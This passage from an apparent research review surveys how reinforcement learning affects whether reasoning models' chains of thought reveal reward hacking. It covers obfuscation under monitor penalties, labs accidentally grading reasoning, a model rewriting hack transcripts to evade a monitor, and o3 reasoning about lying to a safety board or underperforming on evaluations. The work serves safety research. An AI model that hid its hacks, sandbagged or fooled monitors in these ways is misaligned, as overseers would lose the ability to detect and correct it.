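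A copy of the original Llama served as the monitor. In all five settings, the reasoning misled it more and more often into approving answers that it correctly flagged when it saw them without the reasoning. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because a model that breaks the rules more often gives the monitor more chances to be wrong. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was misled in no more than 2 of about 60 cases at any stage, so the increase depended heavily on which model was the monitor.

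### A hidden motive, or none in words?

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A model might construct an argument for the answer it favours and record that argument accurately. Its chain of thought would then be faithful but still mislead the monitor. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hack is ambiguous in a similar way. The model might be leaving out an aim that it could state, or it might have acquired a tendency that it never puts into words.

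Yan and Hewitt ran a test that helps separate these possibilities. They repeated the length experiment without the word limit in the prompt, so a long answer no longer broke any instruction and there was nothing to conceal. The reward score fell from 0.30 to 0.14 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.31 to 0.05 for Nemotron, but rose from 0.34 to 0.51 for gpt-oss-120b. The larger gpt-oss model tended to list many topics to cover, which suggested to the monitor that a long answer would follow. The lower scores for the other two models show that reasoning can be uninformative even when there is no conflict to conceal.

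In another test, untrained copies of the hacking models wrote the output from the hacking models' reasoning. On the length task, the copies exceeded the limit 85% to 93% of the time. The lists of topics in the reasoning led to long answers, but the reasoning didn't present length as a goal. On coding, the copies hacked only 26% to 36% of the time, compared with 59% to 67% for the trained models, so much of what the coding models had learned was missing from their reasoning.

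One loophole that Wang and colleagues tested is an even simpler case. The reward accepted any negative number as correct, and the models learned to solve each problem in the ordinary way and put a minus sign in front of the result. This habit requires no plan, so the models may have had no motive that their reasoning could leave out.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) provide the best evidence, in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, that a model can have knowledge it leaves out of its writing. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with tests that a program could pass without solving the problem, for instance by returning an object that counts as equal to everything. At successive checkpoints, they asked the model about the same set of cheating programs. At step 40, its answers defended 82% of the programs as correct and identified 11% as wrong. By step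 200, the figures were 14% and 74%.

Those figures show what the model could recognise in programs it was given, not what it disclosed about its own. For its own programs, the researchers found separately that about a third of the model's understanding of how the exploits worked came out under direct questioning but not in its chain of thought. However, they asked leading questions about whether there was a way for the program to pass a limited test while failing the task, which could have suggested an idea the model had not used when it wrote the program.

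An experiment gives some reason to think the model used this knowledge. When Beigi and colleagues suppressed the internal signals associated with it, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%. After the researchers corrected the reward, hacking fell from 40% of attempts to 3%, but the model still recognised the exploits about as well as before. When they restored the flawed reward, hacking reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

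So this model could have described its hacks, at least late in training. That doesn't establish that it was concealing them, because the reward didn't favour hiding them. The hacks would also be missing if the text had never needed to mention them.

### Hacks that models write down

Other models write out their hacks in their reasoning. Arditi and colleagues contrast their silent loan model with OpenAI's reasoning models, which typically described the exploits they found in coding tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, also found that models explicitly justified many of their exploits in the chain of thought. In those tests, DeepSeek's R1-Zero hacked substantially more often than the related V3, a difference the researchers attribute to reinforcement learning. More outcome training can therefore accompany more hacking even when much of that hacking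 remains visible.

The difficulty of the hack probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues tested this by writing the answer in the prompt as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. The models took longer to learn to exploit the harder hints but eventually earned nearly full reward from all of them. When a hint required calculation, the model had to work it out in its chain of thought, where a 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch the hack. The same monitor struggled with hints that gave the answer directly and with the minus-sign loophole.

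This is the necessity argument applied to cheating. It doesn't cover a preference for Canadians or for Gemini, because a model can act on such a preference without writing out any steps. Encouraging openness may also have a drawback. Turpin and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to discuss hacks in its reasoning might discover complicated ones it would otherwise have missed.

### Training a model to describe its reward

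Lessons in admission require developers to know roughly what kind of hack to expect. Yan and Hewitt propose a method called reward description training, which instead works out what the reward favours from an ordinary training run:

1. During the first run, they save the model's outputs and rewards on 50 separate questions every ten steps.
2. They show another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, outputs from the five questions on which the rewards varied most. It proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
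3. They add each description to the prompt of the untrained model and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
4. They start a new run from the untrained model and include the description in the prompt for half the attempts at each question. The update then trains the model to produce the successful attempts without seeing the description.

Including the description in only half the attempts matters. When early experiments included it in every prompt, nearly all the reasoning mentioned the reward, whether the attempt succeeded or failed, so training had no difference to reinforce.

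For one coding run, the description stated that the reward favoured programs that fail at least one valid test. After training, the model's reasoning included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The table again averages the three models.

| Task | Hack score, ordinary training | Hack score, with descriptions | Reward score, ordinary training | Reward score, with descriptions |
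|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| **Average** | **0.13** | **0.37** | **0.17** | **0.59** |

The average gains were 0.24 and 0.42, and the monitor caught 85% of hacks, up from 18%. The models mostly continued to hack. The average hack rate fell from 87% to 79%, largely because the share of gpt-oss-120b's answers that exceeded the word limit fell from 100% to 45%.

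False positives also increased. On the coding task, some arose only because programs that fail every test don't count as hacks, which is why the reward score improved much more than the hack score. On the judging task, the monitor wrongly flagged models that were trained on the intended reward and judging as intended, because they repeated the description of that reward in their reasoning. The description stated that the reward favoured a tie regardless of the quality of the responses.

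The method also requires a second training run, which developers might not need if the description is accurate. A developer who reads that the reward favours failing programs can correct the reward instead of training a model to disclose that it is writing them. But the descriptions can be wrong. For two of the three models trained on the sound coding reward, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly described the reward as favouring familiar-looking code over code that worked.

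## What happens when the reward depends on the reasoning text?

When training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to keep misbehaving but leave the evidence out of its reasoning. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, a model that had openly described its cheating continued to cheat under such a penalty, but a monitor that read its reasoning caught almost none of it. Penalties that apply only to the output can have a similar effect. Several developers have also discovered that their graders could read the reasoning during training. In a small run at Google, the share of hacks the model did not mention more than tripled. Anthropic and OpenAI found no clear damage in their released models, but their tests could have missed it.

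### OpenAI's experiment with a reasoning monitor

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI monitored one of its largest training runs as it happened. The model, which was related to o1 and o3-mini and better than both at hard reasoning, had to add features to a codebase so that all the tests passed. OpenAI used GPT-4o, a weaker programmer, to look for cheating. One version of this monitor received only the model's actions and outputs, while the other also received its reasoning.

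During the run, the model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every coding environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. A simple text search could find both afterwards, so the researchers could count how many instances each monitor had caught.

| Monitor | Ending early: caught | Skipping tests: caught | Both hacks: caught | Alarms that matched either hack |
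|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning as well | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column understates the accuracy of both monitors, because an alarm about any other kind of cheating counts as a mistake. The monitor that read the reasoning also found rarer hacks that worked only on particular problems. The researchers knew of few hacks it missed, but they had not searched for them systematically.

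In a controlled experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced reasoning model on similar tasks and made it easy to cheat by editing the tests, which the prompt told it not to do. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed every test after the model's edits but failed at least one of the original tests. This definition misses other kinds of cheating, but editing the tests was the kind the model learned most easily.

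When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more and more often, and it also became more open about cheating. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case. The monitor never changed, so the improvement in detection came from what the model wrote. In the coding experiment by Jia and colleagues, disclosure fell rapidly as cheating spread, so a flawed outcome reward can evidently either increase or reduce disclosure.

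The researchers then rewarded an attempt only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. Throughout training, this model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first one. But it still cheated fairly often, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. This is obfuscation, in which the model keeps misbehaving but its chain of thought stops revealing it.

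A monitor that could also see the edits would have caught cheating this simple, so the experiment shows only that reasoning can stop being informative. Baker and colleagues add that more complex hacks may be harder to hide.

They also tried using the monitor as a filter instead of a reward. For each task, the model produced up to 32 solutions, stopping when the monitor accepted one. Early in training, the model trained with the monitor's penalty produced honest solutions more often than the model trained without it, and its accepted solutions contained no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through training, its accepted solutions began to include much more cheating, while the other model's rate stayed low. Halfway through, the model without the penalty often had no solution accepted in 32 attempts because it kept cheating and writing about it, which is inconvenient for a developer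 but easy to notice.

### Why the benefits came before the damage

A calculation with invented figures reproduces the same order of events. Suppose that at the start of training 60% of attempts are honest, 39% cheat openly and 1% cheat silently. The average rewards are the same as in the earlier example that combined an outcome reward with a monitor's penalty: 0.4 for an honest attempt, 0 for open cheating, which the monitor always catches, and 1 for silent cheating, which it never does. Let each kind of attempt spread in line with its average reward:

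share after n updates ∝ starting share × exp(0.05 × n × average reward)

| Updates | Honest | Cheats openly | Cheats silently | All cheating | Cheating that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 40% | 98% |
| 50 | 76% | 18% | 6% | 24% | 76% |
| 100 | 70% | 6% | 24% | 30% | 21% |
| 150 | 39% | 1% | 59% | 61% | 2% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% | 87% | 87% | 0.2% |

At first, the penalty mostly replaces open cheating with honest attempts. Silent cheating grows faster than honest work from the first update, but it starts out so rare that total cheating still falls for a while.

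A developer can't tell from the monitor's alarms when the improvement ends, because the share of attempts that trigger it falls at every stage, from 39% to 0.2%, whether cheating is becoming rarer or more common. Baker and colleagues point out that developers who had an independent measure of cheating could stop early and keep the benefit. They had one in their experiment because they had chosen the loophole themselves, but developers training on thousands of varied tasks usually don't.

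The table's ending is too pessimistic because it assumes the model never gets better at honest solutions. OpenAI's model did get better at them, and when trained with the penalty, it still cheated less than the model trained without it.

The calculation also suggests that starting with supervised training in openness could delay the damage without changing the direction of later training. If the supervised training had made silent cheating 100 times rarer, at one attempt in 10,000, the cheating would take about 150 more updates to reach the same ratio to honest work.

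### Rewards that agree and rewards that conflict

A reward for the reasoning text doesn't always cause obfuscation. In March 2026, Kaufmann and colleagues proposed sorting such cases by how the reward for the reasoning relates to the reward for the output:

- The two are *in conflict* if the output reward favours some behaviour and the reasoning reward penalises an honest description of it. Monitorability should fall.
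- They are *orthogonal* if the reasoning reward concerns something unrelated to what earns the output reward. Monitorability should stay about the same.
- They are *aligned* if the reasoning reward favours text that helps produce or explain the rewarded output. Monitorability should rise.

OpenAI's experiment is clearly a case of conflict, because the tests rewarded cheating and the monitor penalised any mention of it. Guan and colleagues' penalty for mentioning three topics was closer to orthogonal and had little effect. The disclosure reward in *Learning to Be Monitored* was aligned, and monitorability rose. All three results fit the scheme, but the last two are weaker tests of it, because the three-topic penalty probably seldom applied and the disclosure reward favoured almost exactly what the monitoring score measured.

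The scheme is harder to apply to a whole training run, because the same grader can fall into different classes on different tasks. Suppose a grader rewards reasoning that sounds conscientious. On an arithmetic problem with no shortcut, sounding conscientious has little to do with earning the output reward. On a coding problem with faulty tests, the model earns the most output reward by exploiting the tests, but reasoning that openly describes the exploit won't sound conscientious, so the two rewards conflict. To classify the run in advance, a developer would need to know which tasks the model could hack, and finding that out is one of the main reasons to monitor the reasoning.

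A developer can sometimes remove the conflict by dropping the output reward instead. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview reports that early versions of the model took excessive measures to finish difficult tasks, such as giving themselves more access than they were supposed to have. The company added training environments that penalised this behaviour and gave no reward for completing the task, so doing the same thing covertly would earn no reward. This removes the conflict only in those environments. The model still trained on many others that rewarded finishing the task, and the same parameters produced its behaviour in both.

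### Pressure that comes through the output

Baker and colleagues recommended keeping strong training pressure off the chain of thought so that it stays useful for monitoring. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training can produce reasoning that hides bad behaviour even when graders see only the output, which is the obvious way to follow that advice. It identifies two causes.

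Because the same parameters generate the reasoning and the output, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise to producing safe-looking reasoning.

The other comes from the way that reinforcement learning assigns credit. The model writes its output after its reasoning, and the reasoning affects what the output contains. Suppose a grader takes away one point whenever an answer admits to a shortcut. If the reasoning mentions the shortcut, the answer admits to it 50% of the time. If the reasoning doesn't, the answer admits to it 10% of the time. Mentioning the shortcut in the reasoning then costs 0.4 points on average, although the grader never reads it. If half of all attempts mention it and the learning rate is 0.5, the earlier formula gives

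ΔT ≈ 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.05

so a single update reduces the share of attempts that mention the shortcut by 5 percentage points.

Each cause suggests a remedy. Separate models could write the reasoning and the output, so that what one learns about appearances doesn't carry over to the other. Or the training algorithm could apply the penalty only to the output tokens. The paper introduces two mitigations aimed at these causes and reports a better combination of monitorability and task performance than with regular training. This result and the altered updates tested by Jia and colleagues suggest that developers can protect the reasoning by controlling which tokens a reward affects.

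The effect can also spread to tasks outside the training. Researchers trained two small Qwen models on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a user's mistaken belief or incorrect marks from a grader. They instructed the models to ignore this information but rewarded them for using it. In some runs, a language model penalised any mention of the information in the chain of thought. In others, it penalised mentions only in a summary written afterwards. The researchers trained the models on three sets of these questions at a time, along with 800 ordinary questions, then tested them on a fourth set and on medical questions in which a user held a dangerous false belief.

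When the penalty applied to the chain of thought, the models still exploited the leaked information on the unfamiliar questions, but a monitor that read their reasoning detected almost none of this exploitation. Penalising only the summary produced the same pattern, including on the medical questions. So a penalty on summaries alone could teach a model to conceal its reasoning, even in a subject it had never trained on.

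These results show what can happen, but not how often. The published curves were the clearest examples from four runs. When the researchers worked the leaked information into ordinary sentences instead of marking it off, the concealment carried over less strongly, and for the larger model it carried over clearly on only two of the four sets. The models could also exploit the leaks without written reasoning, so they lost nothing by leaving it out.

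Even the standard penalty for drifting from a reference model may affect whether reasoning stays faithful. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, told models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit the flaws, but the models learned to exploit them anyway during reinforcement learning. The model's reasoning didn't match its hacking in a run with a drift penalty, but it was faithful in a run without one.

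A drift penalty applies to every token, so it is a reward that depends on the reasoning text. It favours whichever kind of hack was more probable in the starting model. If a model that has been asked not to cheat rarely writes a plan to cheat, silent hacking may be the more probable kind. This explanation is speculative, and a difference between two runs could have other causes. If it is right, a stronger drift penalty might keep the reasoning readable while making it less faithful.

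Besides penalties for length, Baker and colleagues list other indirect pressures. If users choose between answers after seeing the reasoning, or a summary of it, their preferences can influence what the model writes. In OpenAI's large runs, staff used the monitor's alarms to decide which flaws in the training environments to fix first. The company had seen no harm from this, but the practice favours hacks that the monitor misses. If 90 of 100 flaws lead to hacks that the model describes and the other ten lead to hacks that it doesn't, developers who repair the 90 leave only the undescribed hacks for further training to reinforce.

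### Anthropic's exposed training episodes

Anthropic does not intend for rewards to depend on its models' reasoning, but they repeatedly have. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the cases up to Mythos Preview, and comments on the post add cases from two later models.

| Model | Share of training episodes exposed | Circumstances |
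|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | not given | Apparently unclear priorities about avoiding exposure |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% | Technical error, concentrated near the end of training |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | about 8% | Technical error that gave reward code access to the reasoning |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | Reported in a comment |
| Opus 4.8 | much lower | Reported in a comment |

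For Mythos Preview, the exposed episodes came from operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic also reports that filters with access to the reasoning selected some of the transcripts used for supervised fine-tuning.

Reasoning can be exposed without affecting the reward. A program that compares a spreadsheet with the right answer will give the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand. One commenter on the post argued that this was probably true of such practical tasks, so the error would have had no effect. Another replied that a grading model might follow general standards of conduct, or might give a lower score if the model had written that it planned to cheat. The reply has some support, because Anthropic says that preference models (models trained to predict which responses people or other judges would prefer)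 received the reasoning in some cases, though it doesn't say how many.

The number of exposed episodes may also have been large. Anthropic hasn't published the size of its runs, but 8% of a run as long as DeepSeek's R1-Zero would be about 426,000 episodes. That is four times as many as in all of Yan and Hewitt's coding run, which was long enough for a model to learn to hack.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but it considers some effect plausible. Its tests give a mixed picture:

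- In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When models wrote long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview.
- On a similar private test, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.
- Replacing its mathematical reasoning with a paraphrase didn't reduce its accuracy, so it wasn't relying on a hidden code in the exact wording.
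- In long conversations, it couldn't reliably keep a password secret, and Opus 4.6 did better.

None of these results isolates the effect of the exposure. Mythos Preview was more capable than its predecessors, which could explain the rise on SHADE-Arena. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, so a comparison between the two models could look reassuring even if the error had harmed both. The paraphrase test covers only reasoning the model wrote down, whereas the main worry about grading reasoning is that a model will leave something out.

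Opus 4.8 provides a slightly better comparison, because its exposure was much lower than Opus 4.7's. According to a commenter who cites Anthropic's documentation, the reduction did not significantly change success on SHADE-Arena or results on monitorability tests based on those of Guan and colleagues. This is some evidence that the exposure had little effect. But the two models may have differed in other ways, and Opus 4.8 could have picked up habits from Opus 4.7 by training on earlier models' text. The same commenter notes that Opus 4.8 had the least control over its chain of thought of any Anthropic model in some time. This could be a benefit of lower exposure or the result of an unrelated change.

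In another of Anthropic's tests, repeated feedback helped a model hide reward hacks. Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of hacks that Anthropic's training monitor reliably detected, trying to make them less noticeable. After one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but none of the hacks fell below the level at which the monitor would report a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second version unrealistically hard on the monitor because the company doesn't train models against it. A model whose grader can read its reasoning gets only a score, which is less detailed feedback, but it may receive hundreds of thousands of scores.

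The post argues that the errors matter most as evidence about Anthropic's procedures. It estimates that checking 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance of finding at least one among 100 is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For the earlier error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, the chance would be at most about 1%. A better check for rare errors is to change only the reasoning in a transcript and see whether the reward changes. The post estimates that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

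One of them believes that Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models, but they don't think the accidents are the main reason. That author suspects that Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its private reasoning and its output, and sometimes does its thinking in the output. Pressure on how the output looks would then carry over to the reasoning, as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes. If so, fixing the reward code would remove only a small part of the problem.

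### A small training run at Google

Google measured the effect of graded reasoning more directly in a small training run where the reward process had access to the model's thoughts. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes this run, which wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the analysis's main findings in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

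If the number of hacks grew by 26%, as the features associated with them did, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, and hacks that the model mentioned would have decreased from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted only the mentioned hacks would therefore have shown a slight improvement while total hacking increased. Hacking-related words fell by 61%, much more than mentioned hacks did, so the model probably also wrote less about the hacks it did mention.

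After Google hid the reasoning from the reward process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout a comparable run. This suggests that the visibility of the reasoning, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the decline. It also fits the prediction that the rate of disclosure will stay about the same when the reward ignores the reasoning.

But this is a single pair of runs, and the quoted passage doesn't give the number of attempts or the strength of the pressure. The runs show that grading the reasoning can cause this kind of damage in a developer's own training setup, but not how much graded training would be safe. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, far more than the model OpenAI had trained directly against a monitor.

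### What OpenAI could and couldn't rule out

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it, too, had accidentally given language models that scored attempts access to the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. The company discovered the problem when it ran a new detection system on earlier training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account.

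OpenAI looked for damage by comparing graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference in their scores. It also found that the monitorability score developed by Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training for a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the monitorability score was unaffected, but it didn't rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

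OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident. The amounts of training it tried weren't enough to change those properties substantially, though all but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models had received.

The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the accident was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern about it. The evidence rules out a large effect on the graders and a broad loss of monitorability, but all the tests could have missed a small, specific effect.

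The comparison between graders, for example, was not very sensitive. Two graders without access to the reasoning might score 3% of attempts differently just because their prompts differ slightly. If access to the reasoning changed 1% of the scores, that change would be hard to detect among the ordinary differences, but it could still affect a lot of training data. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, 1% of the 1.5% of attempts scored by the affected grader would contain about 1.5 billion tokens.

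The reviewer also describes how a model could stop disclosing something important without changing its monitorability score. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader gives a lower score only to those. They would make up 15 in every million attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing anything else in its reasoning. The tests behind the monitorability score don't cover such goals, so they wouldn't detect the change.

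The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action when the model took one, but developers would have lost early evidence that the model had such a goal.

Whether so few examples could teach a model anything depends on the size of the run. In a run as long as R1-Zero's, 15 in a million would be about 80 attempts. OpenAI's runs may be far larger, but their size is a commercial secret. The reviewer thinks it plausible that even this small fraction is more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the subject has used.

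For that comparison, the reviewer assumes that if the reasoning accounts for one part in 10,000 of the variation in reward, training on a million attempts changes the reasoning about as much as training on 100 attempts in which it accounts for all of the variation. This follows from the simplest form of the policy-gradient update with small steps, but the reviewer knows of no strong experimental evidence for it. OpenAI's experiments provide some evidence for the properties they covered, but a model's confidence might respond to training at a very different rate from its willingness to mention a rare goal.

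A developer can also release a model before anyone has a test for a property that matters for monitoring. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control the content of its chain of thought better than any other model tested, including later ones, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. This doesn't show that graded reasoning caused the ability.

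An accident may also affect later models. Redwood Research warns that a later model trained on the affected model's text could inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor, even if the later model's own graders never see a chain of thought. Anthropic acknowledges that older models whose training had discouraged harmful content in their reasoning had this kind of indirect influence on Mythos Preview. OpenAI has since found that training on model-generated data can increase CoT controllability.

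If a model first learns to reason from supervised examples, concealment could therefore be present before outcome training begins. A commenter on the Redwood review suggests that even examples from a perfectly monitorable model might do harm, by teaching the new model that its reasoning should look presentable. The commenter guesses that this doesn't matter much if the supervised stage comes first and doesn't make the model broadly misaligned.

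## What do the largest training runs show?

In two large training runs that OpenAI examined in 2025, chains of thought became easier to monitor early in reinforcement learning and then changed little. In September 2026, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models. More outcome training may have contributed, but OpenAI's later research links better pretraining and some changes in architecture to models' growing ability to solve problems without writing anything down. The same research links reinforcement learning to CoT controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains. An earlier study had found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability.

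### Two runs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper in which Guan and colleagues introduced g-mean². Their 13 evaluations contain 24 test environments. Some involve ordinary problem-solving, while others test for flattery, bias, cheating or lying.

In two of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models, monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level. Anthropic's run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most of the small runs by Xiong and colleagues followed the same pattern, so the plateau isn't limited to one developer or to small models.

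The average can stay nearly flat even when the score on one test changes a lot. If 12 of the 13 scores stayed the same and the other fell by 0.39, the average would fall by only 0.03. Scores were also very low on one kind of test, Scruples, which checks whether reasoning about pleasing the user is visible, so they had little room to fall.

OpenAI calls the two runs "only two datapoints" and warns that much larger runs could still do harm. Limits on length and pressure to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in penalised answers are two of the causes it considers, and both are familiar from smaller experiments. It also mentions noise, because each update relies on a limited sample of attempts and so moves the parameters partly at random. An outcome reward doesn't correct the resulting changes in wording. This random drift grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, so a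 drift too small to notice in one run could be about three times as large in a run ten times as long.

OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then applied reinforcement learning to each with the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It tested each model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match the capability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the small model means using more computation or accepting slightly lower capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

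Every model was trained on the same reinforcement learning tasks, so this experiment comes closer than most to isolating the effect of pretraining. But the researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. Some of the advantage comes from longer reasoning, since models that think for longer are generally easier to monitor.

Follow-up questions may recover some of what a chain of thought omits. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it a question such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. A monitor that also read the model's reasoning behind its reply did better than one with only the original chain, especially when that chain was short. Giving the monitor the reply without the reasoning behind it helped less. A low g-mean² can therefore mean that the model left out something it could still report, although a pointed question might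 also lead it to invent an explanation.

In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code. Outsiders can now look for the same plateau in training runs with public checkpoints.

### Can models control what they write?

Most of these tests measure what a model reveals when nobody has asked it to hide anything. To conceal something deliberately, a model would also need the ability to keep it out of its reasoning while still solving the problem. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, March 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a benchmark for this ability developed in collaboration with OpenAI.

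It has 14,076 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" when working on a genetics question, use only lowercase letters, or end every sentence with a given word. A model's score is the share of its chains that follow the instruction.

The 13 reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the instructions in 2.7% of its chains of thought, compared with 61.9% of its final answers, so the instructions weren't too hard for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction and then kept breaking it.

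Incentives made only a modest difference. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by up to four percentage points. Prompts optimised to increase control worked on the instructions used to develop them but helped little with new kinds of instruction. Larger models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, though the advantage tapered off.

The researchers also followed one open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, through its training and found that its controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. In four model families, they found that controllability was lower after training for reasoning than before it.

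This is a large response to outcome training in the direction that favours monitoring. But the OLMo model, like R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning, so its decline doesn't establish what would happen to a model trained first on supervised reasoning.

Longer chains could also explain much of the fall. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking an instruction in each sentence. It will complete a 50-sentence chain without breaking it 36% of the time, but a 200-sentence chain less than 2% of the time. If training lengthened the chains from 50 to 200 sentences, the score would fall by a factor of about 20, even though the model was just as likely to follow the instruction in each sentence.

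The protection would still be real, because one slip may be enough for a monitor. But it would disappear if the developer later trained the model to keep its reasoning short. When Anwar and colleagues shortened the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, its controllability roughly doubled, even after they adjusted for length.

Following instructions about vocabulary is also very different from hiding a plan, so a model can get a very low controllability score and still write misleading reasoning. In the discussion of Chen, McCarthy and colleagues' work, one commenter was more concerned that a model might steer its reasoning towards a respectable excuse for what it was going to do. One of the researchers replied that this would probably take more effort than avoiding a word. That may be true when a model is instructed to do it, but the loan model trained by Arditi and colleagues slanted its account of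 each applicant without any instruction, because training had rewarded the resulting decisions.

Another commenter pointed out that newer Claude models scored lower than older ones and asked whether the newer models were underperforming on purpose. The researcher thought this unlikely and suggested that newer models may have had more RLVR, or that Anthropic may have put direct training pressure on the older models' reasoning and then stopped. Both explanations are guesses, and only the first would make outcome training the cause.

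### Reasoning about graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), another OpenAI study, tracks what o3 wrote about during part of the reinforcement learning that improved its capabilities, before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how something outside the scenario might grade, reward or watch the model. In one test, o3 submitted private survey answers and then had to give a safety board a copy. It wrote about lying, since the board couldn't check, and then about whether a hidden evaluation would compare the two versions.

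On alignment tests, the share of chains in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this part of the training, although none of its training tasks were alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. In a test that pushes the model to falsify a log, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer chains don't explain the increase there.

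The model's incentives affected how much it wrote about being evaluated. In one version of a question-answering test, the researchers told o3 that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In the other, they told it that scoring below the threshold would. As training progressed, o3 wrote more about being evaluated in the first version, which gave it a reason to underperform, but not in the second.

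An outcome reward could plausibly produce this habit without anyone intending it. A coding model that reasons about hidden tests will sometimes write code that passes them, and GRPO would reinforce that reasoning along with the code. OpenAI saw similar increases in more recent runs and suspects that large amounts of reinforcement learning may generally favour such reasoning in capable models.

Growing metagaming is useful to a monitor as long as the model writes it in words the monitor understands. As training went on, o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for imagined overseers, whether people or programs. The researchers found these uses only through extensive manual reading. Such text could score well on legibility because the words are ordinary English, even though their meaning has changed.

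The researchers also couldn't explain some of o3's worst behaviour from its chains of thought. On the survey test, it took misaligned actions at a high rate throughout the training, with no significant net change, and its reasons became no clearer even as it wrote more about oversight.

Later training, including safety training, changed these habits unevenly. The table compares o3 near the end of its capability training with the released model.

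| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
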